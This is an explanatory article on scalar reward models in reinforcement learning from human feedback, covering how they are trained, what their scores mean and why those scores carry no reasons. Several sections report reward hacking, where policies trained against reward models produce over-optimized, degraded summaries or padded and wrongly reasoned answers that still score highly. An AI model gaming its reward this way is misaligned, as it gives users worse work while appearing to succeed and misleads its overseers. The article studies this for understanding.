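# Scalar reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback and why their scores come without reasons

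## What a reward model does in training a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to give responses that people prefer. Training requires far more responses than people could grade, so developers first train a separate neural network, the reward model, to imitate human graders. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score that stands in for human judgment. The language model then generates responses to many prompts, and training shifts it toward responses that score highly.

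The classic kind of reward model, called a scalar reward model, returns only a number. If it gives 2.3 to one answer about a tax form and 0.8 to another, the gap means that a person would probably choose the first. That answer might have scored higher because it was accurate, polite or longer, and the number would look the same in each case.

### From human choices to a trained model

Before RLHF, the language model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. That goal is not the same as being useful. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* points out that a model trained to predict what a person would say might make up facts when it is unsure. Developers usually then use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to copy example responses that people wrote, and RLHF starts from the resulting model.

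The training data for a reward model comes from comparisons. The language model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a paid worker, the labeler, picks the better one. Two responses, with the better one marked, form a preference pair. Labelers compare responses because people are poor at scoring them directly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) mention in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people in early experiments found it hard to give consistent, fine-grained numbers, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful.

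Training adjusts the reward model on pairs of responses until the preferred response in a pair tends to get the higher score. It uses a formula called the Bradley–Terry model to turn the difference between the two scores into the probability that one response is chosen over the other.

The language model, called the policy at this stage, then trains against the reward model. It writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores the response. A reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. No person takes part in this loop. In OpenAI's summarization work, the loop ran for a million episodes, each consisting of one summary and one score.

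### The objective, and the leash on it

The policy does not chase the score alone. It tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response generated by the policy π, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that response. E is the average over prompts and responses. π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from which the policy started. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π₀. The developer chooses the constant β, which sets how strongly the objective penalizes that divergence.

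For one response, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of giving that response to the frozen copy's probability of giving it. If a response scores 2.0, β is 0.1, and the policy is 20 times as likely as the frozen copy to give it, the logarithm is about 3 and the penalty is about 0.3, which leaves a reward of about 1.7. Small shifts add up over a long response. If each of a hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) has become 16 percent more likely, the whole response is nearly three million times as likely as before, and the penalty is about 1.5.

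In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI give two purposes for this penalty term. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, because there is little reason to trust its scores on very different ones. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, labelers judged only the style of a continuation, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

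### The reward head

A scalar reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced. Inside a language model, each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that each layer updates based on the preceding tokens. Normally, the last layer, called the unembedding layer, turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick the next token. GPT-2, the model that Ziegler and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

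To build a reward model, engineers replace the language model's output layer with a reward head, a linear layer with a single output. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), a close study of the PPO stage, describes this construction, with the score read at the last token. That position makes sense because only the last token's hidden state can draw on the entire prompt and response. If h is that hidden state and w is a list of learned weights of the same length, the score is w · h, the sum of each entry of h times its weight. The head starts from random weights, but everything beneath it comes from a model that can already handle language, which is why tens of thousands of comparisons can be enough.

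Replacing the language model's output layer with one that produces a single score also removes its ability to write. The original model could have written a paragraph on what was wrong with a response. In the reward model, anything the lower layers register about a factual error or a missed instruction can only raise or lower the score.

### Where the method came from

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning goals from people's choices between behaviors back to at least 2011, when two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the approach up to deep neural networks, training agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots rather than to produce text. Contractors watched pairs of clips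 one to two seconds long and chose the better one, typically in three to five seconds. They gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to pretrained language models two years later. With 5,000 comparisons they taught GPT-2 to continue text in a given style, and people preferred its output to the untuned model's 86 percent of the time. But the summarization policies, trained with 60,000 comparisons, became what the paper calls "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the article. Labelers liked these summaries. One explanation in the paper is that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy, so the comparisons may have reflected ease of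 checking as much as quality.

The 2020 summarization project responded by training and monitoring its labelers much more closely, until they agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent agreement among the researchers themselves. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on the labelers' feedback to the human-written references 61 percent of the time, against 43 percent for a supervised model ten times its size.

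OpenAI's InstructGPT, presented in 2022, extended the method from summaries to almost any kind of request. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because training larger reward models could be unstable. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to that of GPT-3, the untuned model it was built from, 85 percent of the time.

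InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other on 72.6 percent of comparisons, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed on 77.3 percent. OpenAI also split its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72.4 percent of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6 percent of the time. So the reward models predicted a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler would have. That is impressive, but people disagreed on roughly a quarter of the comparisons, which limits how accurate such a model can be, and the labels didn't record why they disagreed.

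When OpenAI's labelers evaluated the finished models, they also recorded something closer to reasons by marking whether a response had missed the instruction, made up facts or given harmful advice. The formula that trained the reward model used only which response labelers preferred. OpenAI had already suggested, in its account of the 2020 work, that future work could ask people to explain why one output is better than another.

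### Reward hacking

A reward model stands in for human judgment and can be wrong. Training pushes the policy toward whatever scores well, including responses the reward model scores too highly. Kaufmann and colleagues define reward hacking as agents exploiting loopholes in a reward to reach undesired outcomes while still earning high reward. For a language model, this means producing responses that score higher without being better.

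For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI trained a series of policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and had labelers compare the results with reference summaries to measure how over-optimization sets in. Light optimization improved the summaries. As the policies moved further from their starting point, labelers liked the summaries less while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the scores were anti-correlated with what people preferred. For a post by a 28-year-old asking whether it was too late to take up gymnastics, the over-optimized summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby." OpenAI notes that the best summaries had roughly the same predicted reward as human-written summaries at the 99th percentile, so a higher score was more a sign of over-optimization than of a better summary.

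### Other ways to produce a reward

A learned scalar score is only one source of reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers trained reward models, rule-based rewards and language-model judges. A rule-based reward comes from a program, which typically checks that the final answer matches a known solution and appears in the required format, so the reason for the reward is clear. But rules work only for some tasks. Nobody has a rule for judging a condolence letter, and the same paper notes that rules are hard to write for proofs and for answers with many equivalent forms.

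A language-model judge can assess a wider range of qualities. Developers give a general-purpose model a rubric, which is a set of written criteria, and have it score the response on each one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the reward as a weighted sum, Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y), where cₖ is a criterion, s is the judge's score on it and wₖ is its weight. If accuracy has a weight of 3 and tone a weight of 1, a response that passes on accuracy and fails on tone gets a reward of 3 out of a possible 4. The policy still receives a single number, but a developer can look up which criterion the response failed.

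Process reward models rate each step of a chain of reasoning, so a low score at least points to where a solution went wrong. Models that judge only the end result are called outcome reward models. Developers can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference data, an approach that Kaufmann and colleagues say has regained interest mainly in language-model work.

Speed is a major reason to use a plain scalar model. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) groups reward models with spam filters and other classifiers that map an input to a decision in one or a few passes through the network. A judge model that writes out its assessment is slower because it needs a pass for every token.

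### What laboratories use now

In recent technical reports, scalar reward models are still used, but they are losing their place as the sole source of reward. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, has the clearest description of a mixture. The model's training on general tasks such as writing, translation and role-play combines rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models, which are language models that produce an evaluation as text. According to the report, outcome models give steady signals and make training efficient but are more open to reward hacking, while generative models are more robust but noisier. The passage gives no measurements to support these judgments by the developers, and it doesn't describe how the outcome models are built or how much weight each signal gets. The outcome models are probably scalar reward models in the sense used here, since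 the report separates them from both rules and generative models.

Other developers rely more heavily on judges. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a system that writes research reports, describes a rubric judge as the primary source of reward during reinforcement learning. To keep costs down, the developers had a strong model produce scores with explanations and trained a judge model on them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes going further by training one model both to generate and to judge, so that it uses its own reasoning when scoring, and reports needing only a minimal set of human annotations.

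*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes scalar reward models as what RLHF pipelines typically rely on, but objects that they compress many-sided preferences into "a single opaque score". The team, which builds applications on Qwen models at Alibaba, replaced a scalar reward model with an unmodified language model guided by written principles and backed by programmatic checks. It reports stable gains in the policies it trained. However, the team was testing its own method, and this research comparison does not establish how Alibaba trains the Qwen models it releases.

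All four documents come from Chinese developers. They don't show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use in 2026, or how much of any company's training still relies on a score alone. OpenAI has described its scalar reward models in detail, but those descriptions date from 2020 and 2022.

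## How the score is learned and what the number means

The meaning of a scalar reward model's score depends on how developers trained the model. They train it either as a classifier, to predict which of two responses a person chose, or as a regressor, to predict the rating a person gave.

### Learning from comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952. It gives each competitor a positive strength and sets its chance of winning to its share of the combined strength, so a competitor of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four. In a reward model, the strength of a response is e^r, where r is its score and e is about 2.718. The probability that a person prefers the chosen response to the rejected one is then:

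P = e^(r_chosen) / (e^(r_chosen) + e^(r_rejected)) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_chosen) gives the right-hand form, which depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

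Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the steps. Multiply the probabilities of all the recorded choices together, take the logarithm to turn the product into a sum, and flip the sign to get a quantity to minimize. Each preference pair then contributes this loss:

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the result as logistic regression on reward differences.

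Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, the predicted probability of the recorded choice is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.18 and the loss is 1.70. Training pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down by the same amount. The slope of the loss sets the strength of this push, and it equals the predicted probability of the choice the person did not make. That probability is 0.18 when the scores are in the right order and 0.82 when they are swapped, so the push is over four times as strong when the order is wrong.

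A score is w · h, the reward head's weights times the last hidden state, so the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores is w · (h_chosen − h_rejected). Each training step adds a small multiple of h_chosen − h_rejected to the weights. If the chosen response was more accurate, longer and neatly bulleted, the step raises the reward for all three properties, as far as the hidden states represent them. The model can learn to separate accuracy from length only from other pairs, in which the more accurate response is not the longer one.

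### What the formula assumes

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists several limits of the Bradley–Terry model, including its assumption that preferences are transitive. The model also assumes that odds multiply, so if people prefer response A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. Real preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each two-thirds of the time. No set of scores fits that pattern, so the model's best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either response winning in every pair.

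The model also does not allow for ties. Two equally good responses should get equal scores, but labelers must always pick a winner, so the data records a near-arbitrary choice the same way as a strong preference. And a response gets the same score whatever it is compared with, although a person might judge a plain answer differently next to a brilliant one than next to a careless one.

Developers can train a reward model without the Bradley–Terry formula. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) compares the formula with ordinary classifiers on two public datasets, using another reward model as the standard of quality, and finds that the classifiers generally did better. Scores can evidently rank responses usefully even if the Bradley–Terry assumptions are false, but the gap between two scores gives an exact probability only if those assumptions are true.

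### Learning from ratings

The chip company Nvidia has released several datasets, called HelpSteer, for the other method. Annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The first release has about 10,000 prompts with four responses each, and one annotator rated each response. HelpSteer2 has about as many prompts, with two responses each. Three to five annotators rated every response, and Nvidia averaged their ratings after dropping outliers.

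A regression model for this data has a reward head with five outputs, one per attribute. Training minimizes the squared error, (predicted rating − human rating)². If annotators rated a response 3 for helpfulness, a prediction of 2.2 or 3.8 gives an error of 0.64. This penalty for overshooting keeps predictions close to the 0-to-4 scale, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss always falls as the preferred response's score rises further above the other's. Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward is a regression model trained on HelpSteer2.

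Reinforcement learning needs one number, so someone has to decide how to combine the five attribute scores. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) took a weighted sum and searched for the weights, between −1 and 1, that gave the best results on a benchmark. Named attributes make the parts of such a score easier to read, but the weights were chosen for accuracy rather than from a view about how much an attribute such as verbosity ought to count.

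### The two methods on the same responses

Until 2024 it was hard to say which method worked better, because each had its own datasets. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia collected comparisons for the response pairs that HelpSteer2 annotators had already rated. Annotators marked one response as slightly better, better or much better, with no option for a tie. After cleaning the data, the team had 7,118 pairs. They then trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each method and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A model gets a prompt right if it scores the better response higher.

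| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Regular Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with ExPO | 94.1 |

The margin and scaled versions use the strength of the preference, m, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The margin loss is −log σ(gap − m), so a stronger preference needs a larger gap to reach the same loss. The scaled loss is −m · log σ(gap), which gives a strong preference up to three times the weight of a slight one. If annotators thought one response was much better and the model scored it 1 point higher, the regular loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. The margin version therefore penalizes a correct but modest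 gap heavily. ExPO extends the change in the network's weights from the regression model to the final model further in the same direction.

For comparison, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which is almost five times as large, scored 92.0. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of method matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels, and regular Bradley–Terry ignores how strong each preference was. That seems right, but differences of a few tenths of a point in the table aren't conclusive, because the team used RewardBench results to choose which saved version of each model to report and to tune the ExPO step.

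Ratings and comparisons also seem to contain somewhat different information. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. Training on ratings first and comparisons second worked better than training on either alone. Training in the reverse order scored only 92.2, which the team attributes to the Bradley–Terry model's scores starting far outside the 0-to-4 range.

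The annotators had also written why they preferred one response. Models trained to write such a justification before naming the winner scored 88.1, while models trained to name only the winner scored 90.0. The written reasons did not improve accuracy here, although the team cautions that it had only about 6,600 training tasks and that the annotators wrote their reasons in free form.

### What comparisons leave open

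If we add 100 to both of the earlier scores, 2.0 and 0.5, the gap is still 1.5 and the loss is still 0.20. The loss also doesn't change if training adds 100 to the scores of all responses to one prompt and subtracts 40 from the scores of all responses to another. So r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) fit a set of comparisons equally well for any function c of the prompt alone.

This freedom does no harm to the ideal result of reinforcement learning. For the KL-penalized objective, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the best possible policy as:

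π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

π₀ is the frozen starting model, as before, and Z(x) is whatever total makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Adding c(x) to the scores multiplies both the top and Z(x) by e^(c(x)/β), and the two factors cancel. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to skip the reward model, proves both halves of this. Rewards that differ by a prompt-dependent amount imply the same preferences and have the same optimal policy.

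The constant matters when someone compares scores across prompts. If an answer about taxes scores 3 and a poem scores 1, the loss did not require the tax answer to be better. Developers face this problem when they use a reward model to choose the best training examples from a large mixed pool. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this use with six open reward models and 378 HelpSteer prompts, each with four rated responses. The 30 percent of responses that each model scored highest had average helpfulness ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice.

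The researchers then generated other responses to each prompt and subtracted their average score from each candidate's score. This removes the prompt's overall score level but keeps the order of its responses. Selection got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. So the levels held useful information, even in the three models trained only on comparisons, two of which had the largest drops. This is probably because each model uses the same network to score responses to every prompt, so much of what it learns about good responses to one prompt carries over to others.

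A useful score can still be undependable. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for between a third and two-thirds of the variation in the models' scores, but practically none of the variation in the human ratings. For five of the six models, a cutoff that kept 30 percent of responses in one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 46 to 60 percent on HelpSteer2.

Regression on ratings determines the level of the scores, because its loss penalizes the distance between each score and the rating itself. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models with and without the part of the loss that matches each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, including it raised the rating of the selected responses by 0.12 points. Leaving it out gave slightly better rankings within a prompt, 76.1 percent correct against 75.3, so a benchmark that compares only responses to the same prompt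 would have favored the model that was worse at selection. Another way to address the level is to have people compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* reports experiments in which such comparisons produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons did.

### Where the size of a gap comes from

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can determine how far apart their scores are, as well as their order, but only if people sometimes make mistakes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what unlimited data of various kinds could reveal about a reward. If people always choose the response they value more, their choices reveal only the order, and scores of 3, 2 and 1 fit as well as 300, 2 and 1. If people make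 more mistakes when two responses are closer in value, the rate of mistakes indicates the distance between them. For example, someone who picks A over B 82 percent of the time places A about 1.5 points higher.

Noisy choices therefore provide more information than perfect ones. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form and on having enough data to measure how often people choose each option.

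The size of the gap between two responses' scores matters because, in the formula for the best policy, it multiplies their relative odds by e^(gap/β). With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds in favor of the better-scoring response by about 7, and a gap of 1.5 multiplies them by more than 3 million. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so switching to a reward model with more widely spread scores weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, even if β stays the same.

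The labels often lack the noise that would set the scale of the scores. A typical pair has a single label, and developers remove pairs on which annotators conflict. Wang and colleagues dropped the 10 percent of tasks with the most disagreement and the 22 percent of samples whose votes averaged about zero. This raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Such filtering is sensible if the aim is to learn which response is better, but it also removes evidence that many of the comparisons were close.

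A large network can put almost every training pair in the right order. Statisticians call data separable when a model can order all of it correctly, and training on separable data keeps widening the gap between the two scores in each pair. A gap of 1.5 gives a loss of 0.20, a gap of 3 gives 0.049 and a gap of 6 gives 0.0025. Doubling every score always lowers the loss on such data, and no finite gap brings it to zero.

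Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, note that the loss may have no minimum, and add a small penalty on the squared scores to give it one. Without the penalty, the scores keep spreading until training stops. Wang and colleagues trained their Bradley–Terry models for only one pass through the data because more passes caused overfitting. So the final spread of the scores depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on what people chose.

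As a result, finished models score on very different scales. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score a vocabulary of one-token answers to a single prompt. The average scores ranged from about −30 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B to about +17 for QRM-Llama3.1-8B. A score of 0 would be more than eight standard deviations above the first model's average and more than five below the second's. Version 0.2 of the same Skywork model averaged about −9. ArmoRM, which was trained using ratings, averaged 0.03, and almost all of its scores were within 0.1 of that average. These results show that the models share no common scale, but they don't isolate the effect of separable data, because the models were built in different ways.

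### Reading a single score

The logistic function converts the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt into the probability that a person would choose one over the other. A single score cannot be converted this way, because subtracting 5 from the score of every response to that prompt changes no comparison but does change the result. A response that scored 2.0 would go from 0.88 to 0.05.

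A preferred response can also be wrong. The annotator guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference include the question of what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco. The two sample responses give 8 p.m. and 10 p.m., but the correct answer is 4 or 5 a.m. the next day, depending on daylight saving time. Annotators could mark such a pair as having no valid response, and Wang and colleagues left those marks out of the training data. A reward model will still score both responses, and one will score higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the loss concerns which of two responses should score higher and gives no direct evidence that either is good.

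A score from the best model in HelpSteer2-Preference means little on its own. The model's scores on RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. Regression scores are easier to interpret because 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful. But they are still predictions of annotators' ratings, and annotators who miss an error will rate the response as if it were correct.

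The gap between two responses' scores reflects how reliably people prefer one to the other, not how much better it is or how much depends on the difference. Suppose two versions of a letter differ by one typo, and 98 percent of people choose the clean one. The gap that fits this is 3.9. Now suppose two answers about a drug differ in the dose, one of them dangerously wrong, and only 60 percent of people choose the safe one because most can't tell which is safe. That gap is 0.4, about a tenth of the gap for the typo.

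A score also has no margin of error. Two responses may score the same because people are evenly split between them, or because both are unlike anything in the training data and their scores are unreliable. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, count the missing margin of error among the basic faults of the standard design, and replace the design's fixed features and weights with probability distributions.

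### When annotators disagree

So far "people" has meant one population making the same judgment with some noise, but real annotators have different needs and values and sometimes follow different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for students from low-income families.

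Suppose 80 percent of users come from high-income families and the rest from low-income families. On a scale of 0 to 10, the high-income users would rate an answer without the grant at 6 and one with it at 5, because the extra paragraph is a small nuisance. The low-income users would rate the same two answers at 2 and 10. If everyone picks the answer they would rate higher, 80 percent of comparisons favor leaving the grant out. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons gives the answer without the grant a score 1.39 higher, and a policy trained on that score learns to stop mentioning the grant.

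Regression on the ratings would give the opposite result. The average rating is 5.2 without the grant and 6.0 with it, because the ratings reflect that the low-income users care a great deal. The comparisons don't include that information. They look the same as data from a population in which everyone mildly favors the shorter answer and picks it four times in five.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory that here means the average probability that a response beats another response in the data. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give any response any score.

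Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer response A to B and B to C, while the other 40 percent prefer B to C and C to A. A majority then prefers A to either rival. But everyone prefers B to C, so averaged over its two rivals, B wins 70 percent of its comparisons, while A wins 60 percent and C wins 20 percent. The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

This reward model ranks B first and predicts that people will choose it over A 58 percent of the time, but they choose it only 40 percent of the time. Without C in the data, the model would have ranked A first. So the relative score of two responses can depend on whether a third is in the data, even if nobody's opinion of the two changes.

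Siththaranjan and colleagues show that merging preserves the ranking by average rating when hidden context affects every response in the same random way, as ordinary noise does. Merging can distort the ranking when hidden context affects some responses much more than others, as with the grant. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are. The average is itself an imperfect measure, because a small group with extreme preferences can dominate it.

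A test of this effect used a dataset from Anthropic in which half the comparisons reflect which response is more helpful and half which is less harmful. The labels do not record which question the annotator was answering. Reward models trained on this data then scored pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful response above the safe one in 52.4 percent of cases. One trained only on the harmlessness half did so in 3.7 percent, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on both halves, whose single score combined two standards that conflict on these prompts, preferred the harmful response in 25.1 percent of cases.

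Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a spread of possible scores for each response. A wide spread suggests that the labels conflict. When the researchers judged each response by the bottom end of its spread, the best version preferred the harmful response in 13.4 percent of cases. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model. The spread shows that annotators would disagree about a response, but a person still has to read it to work out what they would disagree about.

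## What an explanation of a score would be, and why the score is not one

A developer who sees a reward model score one answer about a tax form 2.3 and another 0.8 may want to know why. An explanation would identify what in the two answers caused the gap, while a justification would give reasons why the first answer really is better. People often offer one when asked for the other, but what caused the gap can have nothing to do with whether the first answer is better.

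### Explanation and justification

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* draws a similar distinction for human action, between reasons that favor an action and reasons that explain why someone did it. A government might tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, or because some ministers hold stock in a maker of low-sugar drinks. The case for the tax is the same either way, but the explanation is different. Othello's belief that Desdemona has been unfaithful explains why he kills her, but nothing justifies the killing.

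A reward model's score can be explained without being justified. In *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the open reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored two responses to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. One worked through numbered steps to v = 24 and scored 4.8. The other just gave v = 4, with a stated confidence of 95 percent, and scored 2.4. Adding a step-by-step solution to the lower-scoring response raised its score by 1.3, and removing the steps from the higher-scoring one lowered its score by 3.6. The step-by-step layout therefore explains at least part of the gap, but it doesn't justify preferring v = 24, because the steps contain an error and the answer is wrong.

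*The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which concerns law, treats an explanation as one part of a justification, in which a court says both what led to its decision and why the decision is right. For reward models, it is more useful to keep the two apart. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), the makers of early expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules, first offered restatements of the rules as explanations, then found these inadequate and began to add justifications. The review warns that justification can become persuasion. With a reward model, a good argument for a response can make its score look well founded even if the argument had no part in producing the score.

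Explanations also vary in detail. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a high score that is 40 percent due to helpfulness and 60 percent due to length. A developer would learn from this breakdown that length probably counts for too much. But the helpfulness part is another number, which could depend on the facts in the response or on its confident tone.

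### One comparison or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for one score or one comparison, while a general explanation summarizes what a reward model tends to reward across many prompts. For RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues produced many local explanations and grouped them into general ones. Two of the tendencies they found were preferences for plain answers with little commentary and for friendly, validating conversation.

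A reward model may favor both brevity and warmth on average, but these tendencies conflict when one response is curt and the other is warm and wordy. A general explanation that lists the tendencies doesn't show which will prevail. A local explanation could show which one prevailed for that pair, but not what would happen on the next prompt. An engineer investigating one strange score needs a local explanation, while someone trying to predict what a policy will learn needs a general one.

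### Testing an explanation

Suppose the first of the two tax answers gives the correct filing deadline and the second doesn't, and a colleague says this is why the first scored higher. The developer changes only the deadline, to a wrong date, and the score falls from 2.3 to 2.2. The developer then restores the correct date and cuts two paragraphs of repetition, and the score falls to 0.9. The colleague's reason is a good justification of the answer, but it is false as an explanation of the score.

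An explanation of a score is faithful if it identifies what caused the score. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who could would already understand the model. Showing that users make better decisions with an explanation doesn't establish that it is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

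He and colleagues tested explanations by editing responses. They had GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, describe what three reward models had rewarded in 300 pairs of responses. The descriptions were plausible enough that a second language model could tell from them which response had scored higher 75 to 79 percent of the time. But only 35 to 38 percent of the descriptions passed the editing test, which required that adding the described feature to the lower-scoring response raise its score and that removing it from the higher-scoring response lower it. Clumsy edits may have caused some of the failures, and some descriptions may have passed by luck because the test checks only the direction of each change. Even so, GPT-4o often described a real difference between two responses that was not shown to account for the scores.

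Even a perfectly faithful explanation would describe only the reward model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make this point about models that scientists use to study nature. Accurate predictions and a faithful explanation of how the model makes them do not show that the model works the way the world does. Likewise, if an accurate reward model relies on length, that is not evidence that people chose responses for their length.

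### From labels to an unexplained score

The case that a scalar score leaves its reasons hidden rests on four premises:

1. A preference label records which response won, and not why.
2. Many different scoring rules fit the same labels.
3. Training selects a rule for predicting the labels, whether or not it uses the right reasons.
4. The reward head turns thousands of internal values into one number.

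If these hold, nobody could tell the rule behind a score from the score itself or from the model's accuracy on comparisons, even if the rule were exactly the one people would want.

The premise that labels omit the labeler's reasons is the easiest to accept. If one labeler picks a summary because it is accurate and another picks it because it is short, their records are identical. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) gives the example of Reddit users who upvote posts for different hidden reasons.

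### A hundred comparisons

Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, each with one correct response and one wrong one. One reward model rewards only correctness, and another rewards only length.

| Pairs | Response that people preferred | Correctness model | Length model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Correct and longer | Predicts it | Predicts it |
| 10 | Correct but shorter | Predicts it | Misses it |
| 10 | Wrong but longer | Misses it | Predicts it |

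Each model predicts 90 of the 100 choices. The labelers may have cared about correctness and missed ten errors, or they may have liked long answers and made ten exceptions, and the labels fit both explanations equally well.

A policy trained against the correctness model gains nothing by padding a correct answer with three more paragraphs. The length model would reward that padding, but it gives the policy no reward for checking its arithmetic. The difference is greatest on questions the policy can't answer, where the correctness model gives every attempt the same low reward while the length model still rewards longer wrong answers.

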